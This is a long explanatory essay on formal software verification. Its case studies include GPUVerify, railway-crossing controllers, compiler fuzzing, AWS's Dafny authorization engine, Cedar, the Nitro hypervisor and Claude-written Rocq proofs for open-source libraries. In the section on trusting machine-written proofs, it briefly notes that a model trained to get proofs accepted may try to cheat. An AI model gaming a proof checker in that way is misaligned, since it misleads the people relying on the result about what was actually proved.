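Betts and colleagues developed 19 rules for guessing invariants by working some out by hand for a few programs and looking for patterns. They then tested the rules on 383 GPU programs with loops, of which 253 needed invariants. GPUVerify verified 231 of the 253 with the rules and none without them. A new user should probably expect a lower success rate, because the rules came from the same set of programs used to test them, and some proofs also relied on invariants written by people or generated by a compiler. The researchers had also left out 40 programs whose control flow depended on the input data.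 They found races in eight published benchmarks, including one of Nvidia's own examples, and developers had fixed five of them by the time of the paper.

Adding rules also increased the time to process all the programs from 233 to 346 minutes, and one program that GPUVerify had verified within ten minutes no longer finished in that time. Donaldson now sees language models as a promising source of guesses.

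### Why automatic proofs break

*Engineering a Static Verification Tool for GPU Kernels* (Bardsley, Betts and colleagues) reports a test of GPUVerify on 564 programs, with a ten-minute limit for each. The tool verified 422, reported possible defects in 115 and ran out of time on 27. The developers expected most of the 115 to be false alarms, usually because the tool had not found a strong enough invariant. A programmer would have had trouble telling the false alarms from real races.

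Performance also depended heavily on the SMT solver. Fifteen programs timed out with Z3 but finished with CVC4, and eight did the reverse. One optimisation, which removed unnecessary checks on arrays that a program never writes to, increased the checking time for one program with CVC4 from 4 seconds to 49, even though it should only have made the problem easier to solve. A full set of optimisations cut another program's checking time with Z3 from 543 seconds to 6, but across the benchmarks checking was only about twice as fast.

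This unpredictability comes from the way solvers search. They use rules of thumb to choose which case to try first and which known facts to use. Facts that begin "for every *x*" are especially difficult because the solver cannot try every *x*. It usually applies such a fact only when the formula contains an expression of a certain shape, called a trigger. For example, the trigger for the fact that reversing any list leaves its length unchanged might be "reverse(*x*)". If the formula contains "reverse(L)", the solver will apply the fact to L. If an edit removes that expression, the solver may never use the fact, even where it would have completed the proof. If a trigger matches too easily, each use of the fact can create new expressions that set off further triggers, until the solver runs out of time.

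This causes much proof brittleness. A harmless edit can change the order in which the solver tries things, and an unlucky order can lengthen a search from one second to several hours. Donaldson points out that users control the solver only indirectly, through annotations, and that they learn little from a failed proof about what to change. At Amazon, brittleness grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

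GPUVerify's developers avoided "for every" facts where they could. Later versions chose one arbitrary location and checked for races there, instead of reasoning about the whole set of locations a thread had accessed. Since the location could be any of them, the proof covered them all. This helped, but the solvers remained unpredictable. Donaldson suggests that an AI agent could do some of the repair work by adjusting invariants, triggers and solver settings until a broken proof succeeds again.

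The two-thread abstraction also causes false alarms. Suppose one step of a program stores a different slot number for each thread in shared memory, and in the next step each thread writes to its slot. There is no race, but GPUVerify reports one because it treats the stored numbers as arbitrary, which allows both threads to have the same slot. In *Barrier Invariants*, Chong, Donaldson and colleagues developed a richer description of shared memory for such data-dependent programs, but programmers have to write the additional facts by hand. Donaldson still considers the abstraction a good trade-off because these programs were a minority.

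The tool also missed some races by design, because it assumed that arrays with different names never overlap. An engineer at the benchmarking company Rightware noticed that the tool would approve a program that raced when passed the same array twice. This didn't happen in any of the 564 programs. Dropping the assumption would have produced false alarms almost everywhere, so the developers kept it and added a warning.

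Donaldson's overall view is that GPUVerify scaled well enough, but that this depended on an abstraction specific to GPU programs. Unpredictable automated reasoning, not program size, ultimately limited the tool.

### Two controllers for the same crossing

In *Formal Safety Analysis in Industrial Practice*, Daskaya, Huhn and Milius (2011) tried automatic verification on two level crossing controllers that Siemens provided. Developers had built both in SCADE, a commercial tool set for safety-critical software that includes a model checker. The controllers did the same job, for a crossing with two routes and two groups of lights and barriers, but one consisted of state machines and the other described how data flowed through a network of operations. The researchers deliberately did not tailor the models to the checker.

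Their method, Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis, uses a model checker to do part of a hazard analysis. People first list the possible faults and define the hazard. This study had ten faults, such as a stuck barrier, and the main hazard was the controller reporting the crossing as secured while one group of lights and barriers is off. The checker then determines which combinations of faults can cause the hazard, starting with no faults, then single faults, then pairs. Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn had already applied the method to a crossing in *Formal Safety Analysis of a Radio-Based Railroad Crossing Using Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis*, and Guedemann, Ortmeier and Reif had built it into SCADE, promising a largely automatic safety analysis.

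With no faults, it proved the state-machine design safe in 15 seconds and the data-flow design in 322. One fault, an unwanted switch-off of the warning lights, could cause the hazard by itself. After excluding that fault and some implausible combinations, the researchers had 30 pairs left to check:

| | State machines | Data flow |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per single fault | 64 seconds | 336 seconds |
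| Pairs that can cause the hazard | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs proved harmless | 5 | 0 |
| Pairs left undecided | 23 | 28 |

In both dangerous pairs, a barrier is stuck and a sensor fails to detect it. The checker found each pair within a second, because a single bad run is enough to show that a pair is dangerous. To prove a pair harmless, it has to show that no possible run is bad, which it could not do in a reasonable time for most pairs.

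These are not large systems. The state-machine design has five main components with 12 to 27 states each, which gives at most about 1.5 million combinations. Timers and other variables multiply that number, causing the same state explosion as in the toy crossing.

Some faults can cause the hazard, so the safety requirement was that the dangerous state must not last and the controller must stop reporting the crossing as secured as soon as possible. When the researchers checked whether the state-machine design always did this within three cycles, the checker had produced no answer after a week. They restricted the range of the clock, removed inputs that could not affect the result and reduced the crossing to one route and one group of lights and barriers, but these changes were not enough to get an answer.

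Splitting the requirement between components worked for every component except the one that controls the lights and barriers. The researchers translated that component by hand into a model for Uppaal, which specialises in timed systems, and Uppaal proved the property within seconds. The SCADE model had to step through many cycles waiting for a timer to run out, whereas Uppaal could skip to the next event. The researchers tested the translation but did not prove it correct, so the proof depends on the translation being right.

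Modelling style made a large difference, but neither style was consistently better. The state-machine design was faster to check for faults and easier to simplify or translate. But for the requirement that the dangerous state must end, the checker succeeded on a reduced version of the data-flow design in 130 seconds, without splitting. Daskaya and colleagues think this was because that design's route controller received the fault signal directly from the lights and barriers. They could not fully explain the other differences, so their results would have given developers little guidance on how to make a design easy to verify.

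In *Observations on formal safety analysis in practice*, Huhn and Milius (2014) report that they eventually classified all the relevant fault combinations, once they had identified a crucial property specific to the design, similar to the requirement that the dangerous state must end. The automatic method could therefore produce a complete answer, but only when used by people who understood both the controllers and the limits of the checker. In *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems*, Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig (2021), of Siemens, said that safety analyses generated by model checking had not yet reached industrial practice. There was demand for a better method, since they also described manual analysis of an entire system as increasingly difficult or even unfeasible.

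### Random testing and small models

When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether they could trust the GPU compiler. A proof about a program is of limited use if the compiler then introduces a bug. He and a student built CLsmith, which generates random programs and compares the results from different compilers. This method, called differential testing, involves investigating every difference. It found more than 50 compiler bugs and raised no false alarms.

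Compilers for graphics programs were harder to test, because the language rules allow small differences in arithmetic, so a program has no single correct image. Donaldson's next tool, GraphicsFuzz, changes a program in ways that should not affect its image, for example by adding code that never runs, and draws both versions on the same device. A clear difference between the images points to a compiler bug. GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that the team tried. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. In 2018, Google bought the company that grew out of this work. It used the technique to improve a test suite for graphics drivers, which is also part of Android's compatibility tests.

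This kind of random testing, or fuzzing, works on software with millions of lines of code because it needs only valid inputs and a way to recognise a wrong output, not invariants or a model of the system's internals. It also tests the real compiler and hardware, which most proofs assume to be correct. But it can't guarantee that the software is correct, because a month without failures may only mean that the fuzzer never generated an input that triggers a bug. The number of bugs it finds also depends on how reliable the software was to begin with. Fuzzing is clearly the better choice for finding bugs in a graphics driver. For the railway crossing, a proof that a pair of faults is harmless would be stronger evidence than a million random simulations without an accident, provided that the model is accurate.

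Donaldson still uses formal methods on small models. He justifies this by the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most defects in a model show up in some small example, so checking every example up to a modest size should find most of them. His group and engineers at Google applied this to SPIR-V, a language that graphics software uses to pass programs to GPU drivers. Its rules for loops and branches were complex and ambiguous. The team modelled them in Alloy, a tool that searches all examples up to a chosen size, and compared the results with the specification, existing tests and the engineers' judgement. All the problems appeared in small examples. After fixing them, the team checked well beyond the size at which the last problem had appeared and found no more. The official specification now uses the team's simpler rules.

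The hypothesis fits the faulty two-track crossing controller, which fails with as few as two trains, but not the crash in Verdi, which occurred only with a backlog of more than 500,000 requests. A small model is therefore better evidence about how the parts of a system interact than about what happens when the system runs out of memory or time.

### What engineers at Bosch said

For *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch. One verification expert had seen model checking reveal potentially critical errors even in small state machines for switching autonomous driving functions on and off, and said conventional tests would never have found them. Of the 41 engineers, 29 thought formal verification would definitely or very probably make systems safer.

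They were less positive about using it. Thirty found it hard to identify inconsistent formal specifications, and 18 found formal notation hard to understand, while 14 found it easy. Some doubted that the methods would scale or be worth the cost, and one safety engineer had seen such ideas "failing too many times in industry". The participants, recruited through company mailing lists and personal referrals, all had some experience with formal methods. Engineers without that experience would probably find the notation even harder.

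Thirteen engineers also took part in an experiment on understanding failed checks. They first tried to diagnose a fault in an airbag system from a model checker's raw output. They then watched a video about a tool the researchers had developed to explain such output, and used its explanations to diagnose a fault in a power steering system. Most found the explanations quicker and easier to understand. But the experiment had no control group, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or an easier second problem could account for some of the improvement. The need for better explanations is better supported, because GPUVerify's users also struggled to tell whether a failed proof meant a bug in the program or a missing invariant.

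## Replacing a live cloud service with proved code: Amazon's authorization engine

GPUVerify looks mainly for one kind of mistake. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, took on a more ambitious job, using an SMT solver to prove that a program always gives the answer its specification requires. The program decides whether to allow each request to AWS. It was to replace an older one that handled about a billion requests a second, and customers depended on the old program's exact behaviour. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes the four-year project.

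### What the engine decides

AWS customers control access to their data by writing policies. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain users certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under extra conditions. The authorization engine compares each request with all the relevant statements.

One example in the paper is a policy that lets a user called Eve read and write files in her own folder if their names start with "photo-" and end in ".jpg". Suppose her company adds a second policy that denies everyone permission to write to that folder. The engine would then give these answers:

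| Eve's request | Does an allow match? | Does a deny match? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read photo-cat.jpg | Yes | No | Allow |
| Write photo-cat.jpg | Yes | Yes | Explicit deny |
| Delete photo-cat.jpg | No | No | Implicit deny |

The second row shows a rule that AWS promises in its public documentation: a deny overrides any number of allows.

A wrong "allow" can expose private data, and a wrong "deny" can stop a customer's application from working. At a billion requests a second, a fault that affected one request in a trillion would still cause an error about every 17 minutes. AWS already put every change through tests, several rounds of code review and attempts by outsiders to break in. But after the engine had been in use for about a decade, the engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that complex changes were safe, and in 2019 they decided they needed more assurance.

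The team first considered proving the existing Java code correct, but the available tools worked poorly with features the code used heavily, such as exceptions and data that changes in memory. So the team wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write conditions alongside the code, Dafny turns them into logical formulas, and an SMT solver tries to prove them. Where the solver fails, the programmer adds intermediate proof steps.

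### Recovering a specification from old code

The seL4 team could decide what their kernel should do. The Amazon team had to find out what an existing program did, from its source code and from documentation that was only partly precise. They wrote their findings as a specification that could itself run. Its main function, in plain words, is:

`if some deny statement matches the request: explicit deny`
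`otherwise, if some allow statement matches: allow`
`otherwise: implicit deny`

Because the specification could run, the team could test it against the old engine before proving anything. In early 2020, Dafny could not yet produce Java, so they spent two months writing a temporary 1,100-line version in Scala. They ran the old engine's tests on it and then compared the two programs on random inputs. A random request almost never matches a random policy, so the programs would have agreed simply by denying nearly everything. The engineers therefore wrote input generators by hand that made matches likely.

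After about three person-months, the tests covered 83% of the code's instructions and 72% of its branches, and had exposed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine. Chakarov and colleagues call this work extremely valuable, because they got useful feedback on the specification from proof and production data only much later.

The team also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, most of which anyone who had read the documentation would expect. The lemma for "deny overrides allow" states that if the list contains a policy *p*, *p* contains a statement *s*, *s* matches the request, and *s* is a deny, then the engine answers "explicit deny". The proof follows the function above. Since *s* exists, the condition on the first line is true, so the function returns "explicit deny" and never reaches the line about allows.

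That argument covers lists of any length in any order, which no set of tests could do. The guarantee is still modest. An engine that explicitly denied every request would satisfy the lemma. The lemma also depends entirely on how the specification defines "matches". If that definition wrongly excludes a deny statement that should match a request, the lemma remains true and the request may go through.

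### Writing and proving a faster version

The specification favours clarity over speed, for example in how it handles wildcards. In a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg", the star can stand for any text, including none. When the specification reaches a star, it tries both dropping the star and keeping it while dropping one character of the text. This is easy to understand but can be extremely slow. There are about 212 million ways to divide 30 characters among ten stars, and in a bad case the specification may try a large share of them. The production version takes time that grows only with the square of the input's length. Of its 220 lines, 111 exist only to help the verifier and disappear when the program is compiled.

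The new engine has roughly one fast method for each function in the specification. The team proved that each method returns the same value as its matching function on every input, so engineers could verify the methods one at a time. This was easier than verifying seL4, which has system-wide invariants, because an authorization engine only computes an answer from a request and some policies, and has no records to keep consistent between calls.

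The finished engine is small:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs, in Dafny | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's libraries, in Dafny | 1,557 |
| Implementation, in Dafny | 2,751 |
| Java generated from the implementation | 3,303 |

The team counted about five lines of specification and proof for each line of implementation, compared with 20 for the first version of seL4. The solver probably accounts for much of the difference, because it fills in proof steps that people must write out in Isabelle.

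The 1,557 lines of assumptions describe how Java's lists, strings and other library code behave. Dafny accepts these assumptions without proof, so they are part of the trusted base.

### Keeping the proofs working

The project was meant to make changes easier, but brittle proofs became a serious problem as it grew. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, which sometimes blocked unrelated updates and delayed deployment by up to 14 days.

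The team first moved all verification to a shared cloud system, so a proof could no longer pass on one engineer's machine and fail on another's. Running many proofs in parallel also cut the wait from 30 minutes to under 10.

The team then began to measure brittleness. The solver makes some arbitrary choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. The team ran each proof with several seeds, recorded how much work the solver did each time, and divided the standard deviation by the average. If three runs take 9, 10 and 11 units of work, the score is 0.1. If they take 2, 3 and 25, the average is still 10 but the score is 1.3, so a harmless edit could easily push the proof past its time limit. An automatic report showed these scores during code review and blocked changes that made the proofs much less stable.

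Finally, they rewrote the worst proofs to give the solver less freedom, hiding function definitions by default and revealing each one only where a proof needed it. In the module that handles text, this raised the number of proof lines from 300 to 1,100, while the solver's work on the brittle parts fell about a hundredfold. Across the project, the number of brittle conditions dropped from 41 to 4. So automatic verification may need little proof per line of code at first, but a team may have to write more by hand later if it wants to keep changing the program.

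### Generating Java that people could review

The rest of the system was in Java, so the team had to translate the engine from Dafny. Dafny's standard compiler produced slow Java full of odd names and redundant brackets. Readability mattered because the people who would operate the new engine, and who knew the old one best, were not Dafny experts. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, a talk about the same project, describes a large code base, many of whose developers are unfamiliar with formal methods.

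The team therefore wrote its own compiler, which handles only the parts of Dafny that have a close equivalent in Java and translates them almost line by line. The operators could review the resulting Java like any other code and debug it while on call.

Nobody has proved this compiler correct, so it is also part of the trusted base, and trusting the proof means trusting that the engineers' checks found all the compiler bugs that matter. The engineers checked the compiler's output with a tool that looks for errors such as missing values and unintended side effects. They also generated random programs and compared the results with those from Dafny's standard compilers, which exposed several bugs in the new one.

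### Running in the shadow of the old engine

Throughout 2023, the new engine ran beside the old one in production, a practice called shadow testing. Both evaluated the same requests, but only the old engine's answers took effect, and the system recorded any differences. The testing began with 0.1% of samples and rose to 100% as differences became rarer.

Shadow testing found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs. That precision seemed unnecessary because policy changes take seconds to spread through the cloud, but the old engine kept milliseconds. Suppose a policy denies requests made after 12:00:00.500, and a request arrives at 12:00:00.700. The old engine denies it, but the new one treats both times as 12:00:00, so the request doesn't count as late and the deny doesn't match.

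Proof could not have caught this, because the new code agreed with its specification and neither matched the old engine's behavior here. The lemma that denies override allows still held, since it applies only to denies that match. Other mismatches involved unusual wildcards and the representation of Unicode text, which the 13 corrections from the earlier random tests had not covered either.

The team deployed eight versions in this way. The last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, which equals less than 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. If the samples had been independent, finding no differences would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a wrong answer about every four days at that rate. Real traffic also repeats itself, so the test covers rare policies less well than its size suggests. After the launch in early 2024, the team ran the old engine as the shadow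 for a month and again found no differences.

Few systems could produce this kind of evidence. A railway could run a new crossing controller alongside an old one, but with 200 trains a day it would need nearly 14 years to collect a million samples. The method also needs an existing system whose decisions are worth copying. If the old engine had a fault that contradicted none of the 52 lemmas, the new one probably has it too. This was mostly acceptable for AWS, because customers had built their policies around what the old engine actually did.

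### What AWS got for four years' work

A third of the effort went into specification, proofs and implementation, a third into the compiler, and a third into testing and validation. An estimate based only on the size of the proofs would therefore have been far too low. Chakarov and colleagues do not give a total in person-years, but their paper has 38 authors, so the effort was clearly large for an engine of about 3,000 lines.

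The new engine is about three times as fast. The time per decision fell by 65% on average across all services. At four of the busiest services, it fell by 85% for the slowest one in a thousand requests. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, gives a lower figure of 50% faster in AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, and reports that no one noticed the switch. The proofs helped with speed because engineers could try aggressive optimisations and check that the answers stayed the same. No optimisation caused a wrong answer during shadow testing. But the old engine had been accumulating features for over a decade, and a careful rewrite without proofs, which nobody tried, might also have made it much faster.

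The main benefit was supposed to be that changes would be safer. To add a feature, the engineers can now prove that the new specification agrees with the old one wherever the feature isn't used, and then prove that the new code meets the new specification. The team reports that it has already made changes quickly and with confidence, but gives no figures. Cook gives figures for another system, the index of Amazon's storage service S3, where formal specification helped shorten the interval between updates from three or four months to one or two.

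The 3,303 lines of Java protect more than 200 services, each vastly larger than the engine. This works because every request must pass through the same small program, much as the device for connecting to secret networks relied on seL4 and one small component. The proof does not cover the services, which must send the engine the correct query and enforce its decision, or the customers' policies. If a company's policy allows everyone to read its payroll files, a correct engine will let everyone read them. Several types of policy may also affect the same request, and *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate tool for analysing their combined effect.

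### Cedar: proving a model and testing the code

AWS also developed Cedar, an open-source policy language that other companies can build into their own applications. Its developers chose an approach that took less work, which *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) calls verification-guided development. They wrote a simple model of Cedar in the proof assistant Lean and proved properties of it, including the same rule about denies. They then wrote the production code separately in Rust and used differential testing to compare it with the model.

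The Lean model has 1,673 lines, the proofs 5,714 and the production code 15,693. The difference between model and code comes from optimisations, helpful error messages and parts such as the parser, which reads the text of a policy and has no model at all. Each day, the team tests each property for six hours, which produces millions of inputs for most of them. By the time of the paper, proof and testing had found 25 bugs between them:

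| How the team found them | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Building and proving the model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust authorizer with the model | 6 |
| Comparing the Rust validator with the model | 4 |
| Testing whether policies approved by the Rust validator could still cause type errors | 3 |
| Testing the parser and formatter | 8 |

Testing found 21 bugs and the proof work found four, but testing covered much more code, and eight of its 21 bugs were in parts without a model. One of the four bugs from the proof work could have made the validator run forever, and Disselkoen and colleagues think it would have been hard to find by testing.

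Cedar's validator checks policies for errors, such as a misspelt attribute, before they run. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error when it runs, so a misspelling in a policy meant to forbid something could silently remove the protection. The most difficult Cedar proof shows that a policy accepted by the validator can never cause a type error.

That proof was also the main reason the Cedar team abandoned Dafny, in which it had written its first models. *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (Cedar, 2023) argued that such proofs had to be highly detailed to remain robust, which suited a proof assistant better than Dafny's automation. The team retired the Dafny version in March 2024. The validator proof had been about 2,000 lines long in Dafny. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the Lean version was 4,686 lines long and took 18 person-days to write, and checking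 every Cedar proof and compiling the models took about three minutes. The authorization team kept Dafny but also ended up writing longer proofs with less automation. Both teams seem to have concluded that a proof that must survive years of changes needs more human guidance than one that has to pass once, though two teams in one company are a small sample.

Cedar's developers considered closing the gap between model and code. They could have written everything in Lean and used the C code it generates, but few programmers know Lean, and faults in the generated C would have been hard to trace. Tools for proving Rust code directly could not handle enough of the language. So Cedar's developers use tests to check that the production code matches the specification. For the authorization engine, a proof covers the source code, and tests cover the compiler that translates it. Chakarov and colleagues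 reasonably claim higher assurance for their engine on this point.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) compares Cedar with a rival method and concludes that both shift trust to other components rather than eliminate it. The same is true of Amazon's engine, which now relies on the compiler and the descriptions of Java's libraries being correct. Cedar's developers have since extended their proofs to questions about policies, such as whether one set permits everything that another does. *Lean*, a presentation on the proof assistant, notes that the answers still depend on an unproved SMT solver and the code that prepares its input.

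### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's largest published proof concerns a hypervisor, the software that lets virtual machines belonging to different customers share one physical computer. The existing Nitro Hypervisor kept these machines apart, but it also contained device drivers and business logic, and it wasn't designed for verification. To get a part small enough to prove, AWS moved the isolation work into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed the rest of the hypervisor's direct access to customers' machines. The hypervisor still handles tasks such as choosing which machine runs next, but it must call the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data.

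The team wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust and verified it in Isabelle. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the project in December 2025. They had grown to 330,000 lines by June 2026, when AWS made the engine generally available on computers with its Graviton5 processor.

One of the theorems concerns confidentiality. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains the idea with two simple machines, each with a public register that an observer can see and a private one that the observer can't. Both public registers contain 0, so the machines look identical, but one private register contains 0 and the other contains 1. If a program now sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one is 1, the machines look different, and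 the observer has learned the secret. The theorem rules this out for the operations it covers, because two states that look the same to an observer before a step must look the same afterwards, except for information that the design deliberately releases.

Most of the Nitro hypervisor remains unproved, although AWS vice president Ali Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Within the isolation engine, the proof covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. At a 2026 conference on theorem proving, Becker, Chong and colleagues listed device management and the virtual interrupt controller among the parts still to be verified. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. These limits are reasonable for a first release, but a customer who read only the headline claim would not know about them.

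Almost all the evidence about these three projects comes from people who worked on them at Amazon, and some of it is in blog posts that also advertise the product. Cedar's claims are the easiest for outsiders to check because its models, proofs, code and tests are public. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, AWS has published its general proof library and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

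## Machine-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Amazon's team took four years to specify, prove and launch an authorization engine of about 3,000 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and a startup called Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 existing libraries in a few weeks. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used open-source software. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof and far more than anyone could read.

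### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. Together with the failures that the fuzzer watches for, this already settles most of what a specification has to settle, namely which code to run and what counts as going wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 entry points. In plain words, the statement to prove was:

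`for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally,`
`with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion`

A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program should be using. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false.

The proofs cover every input, whereas a fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second would need about nine years to get through every possible six-byte input.

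Suppose a toy library reads files that begin with a four-byte number *n*, the length of a name. The library rejects the file if *n* is more than 100. Otherwise it copies *n* bytes into a 100-byte buffer (positions 0 to 99) and writes a zero at position *n*. This works if *n* is below 100, but if *n* is 100, the zero overwrites whatever is stored just past the end of the buffer. A random four-byte number has one chance in 4.3 billion of being 100. Real fuzzers do better because they track which inputs reach new code, but a bug that depends on several exact values can still go undetected for years.

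A proof has to cover every value of *n* that the library's check allows. The last write is safe only if *n* is at most 99, but the check also allows 100, so the proof cannot be completed until someone changes the check to reject 100.

Claude's proofs cover the instructions that the processor runs, not the source code. The compiler therefore does not have to be trusted, whereas Amazon's proof covered the engine's source code and relied on tests to check its compiler. One description of the processor also works for programs in any language. The drawback is that the proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so these proofs are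 much longer than seL4's for the same amount of source code, although they prove far less.

That length would have ruled out the method if people had to write the proofs. The length also makes the result more impressive than the tests of language models on seL4, where people had already stated the lemmas. These libraries had no earlier proof to take lemmas from.

The case for proofs that cover the whole compiled program gets some support from lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean (kirancodes.me, *who watches the watchers*). jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays the results of fuzzing it. In 105 million runs, the library's own code produced no memory errors, but the fuzzing found two bugs outside the part that the proofs cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean adds to its programs. A proof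 about the whole compiled program would have had to cover the runtime too.

### What the proofs found and what they leave out

The project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These bugs are perhaps the easiest part of the work to believe, because a maintainer can run an input that triggers one and watch the program fail without knowing Rocq. The total gives little indication of how many an attacker could have exploited.

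Where a library needed a fix, Claude also wrote one. The theorem then applies to the corrected version, so it offers no assurance to users who have not installed the fix. Anthropic has published proofs for the targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and has invited outsiders to check them. The figure of 123 counts only successes, so it does not show how often Claude succeeded.

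The theorems rule out crashes, but they rule out wrong output only where an entry point checks the results itself. Without such a check, an image library that turned every photograph upside down would pass. If a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that nothing has changed, the theorem covers that assertion for every input up to the limit. The theorems don't cover functions that no entry point calls.

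Wrong answers can also be security problems, for example if a program accepts a forged password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs. The simplest worked best, but this kind of search, like fuzzing, gives no guarantee.

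Two smaller parts of the October project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, Python's standard implementation, behaves. The team then compared the interpreter with CPython by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both, much as Amazon had compared its specification with the old engine. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

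The theorems about the libraries also assume a simpler computer than most people own:

| | In the proofs | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | Usually x86 or ARM |
| Standard C library | musl, built into the program | Usually glibc, loaded when the program starts |
| Threads | One | Often several |
| Memory | A fixed budget | Varies |
| Input | Under 64 MB | Sometimes larger |

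Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge the differences in processor and C library. The proofs also leave out hardware faults and depend on their description of Linux being accurate. A buffer overflow in C usually affects every processor, so a proof for RISC-V is probably good evidence about the same library on a laptop. But it doesn't prove the laptop version correct, because a different compiler has produced different instructions.

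*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives an idea of how much harder it is to verify programs on ordinary computers. In musl on RISC-V, the function that compares two strings has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. The version that glibc selected for the team's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because programmers have optimised it heavily for speed. A plain C program with glibc on x86 also tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own first line as one with musl on RISC-V.

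The team began in mid-September 2026, combining AI models with expert guidance, and by the end of October had proved a security property of one complete x86 program. Their theorem has an unusual gap in that a run may crash or get stuck during start-up, although every run that reaches the program's main function must end in a specified way. The theorem also assumes one particular processor model, a single thread and a C library built into the program. Moving from RISC-V to x86 therefore looks demanding but feasible, while threads and libraries loaded at start-up still need to be handled.

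### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

Claude makes mistakes, and a model that has learned to get proofs accepted may also try to cheat. For most of the 180 million lines, neither problem matters, because Rocq checks every step by fixed rules. In the toy library, the rules allow the step from "*n* is at most 99" to "position *n* is inside the buffer". If Claude draws the same conclusion from "*n* is at most 100", Rocq rejects the step and Claude has to try something else, so failed attempts only use up computing time.

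Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that human reviewers have to worry about every line of AI-written code, but can ignore a machine-written proof and concentrate on what it is supposed to prove.

A project at Google shows how much reading that can save. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved security properties of the reference code for Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One agent drafts the specification under human guidance, and other agents then try to prove it in Lean. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, so people need to trust one line for every 250 lines of proof. Still, 26,000 lines is three times the length of the seL4 kernel, and a mistake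 in any of them could matter.

Nothing in this arrangement protects against a statement that says the wrong thing, or against a bug in the checker itself.

### Proving the wrong statement

A formal statement can look right and mean something else. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. A careless Lean version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little harm, because nobody will be able to prove the statement.

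It is much worse when the mistake makes a statement too easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark for programs that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The researchers gave one such program a deliberately wrong piece of reasoning: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The program produced this:

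`for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51`

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number gives 5. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and here A is always false. The formal statement is therefore true, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it, even though the informal claim is wrong. It would be just as easy to prove that the answer is a million. All the specially trained translation programs in the study made this kind of silent change, and those best at translating correct statements did it most.

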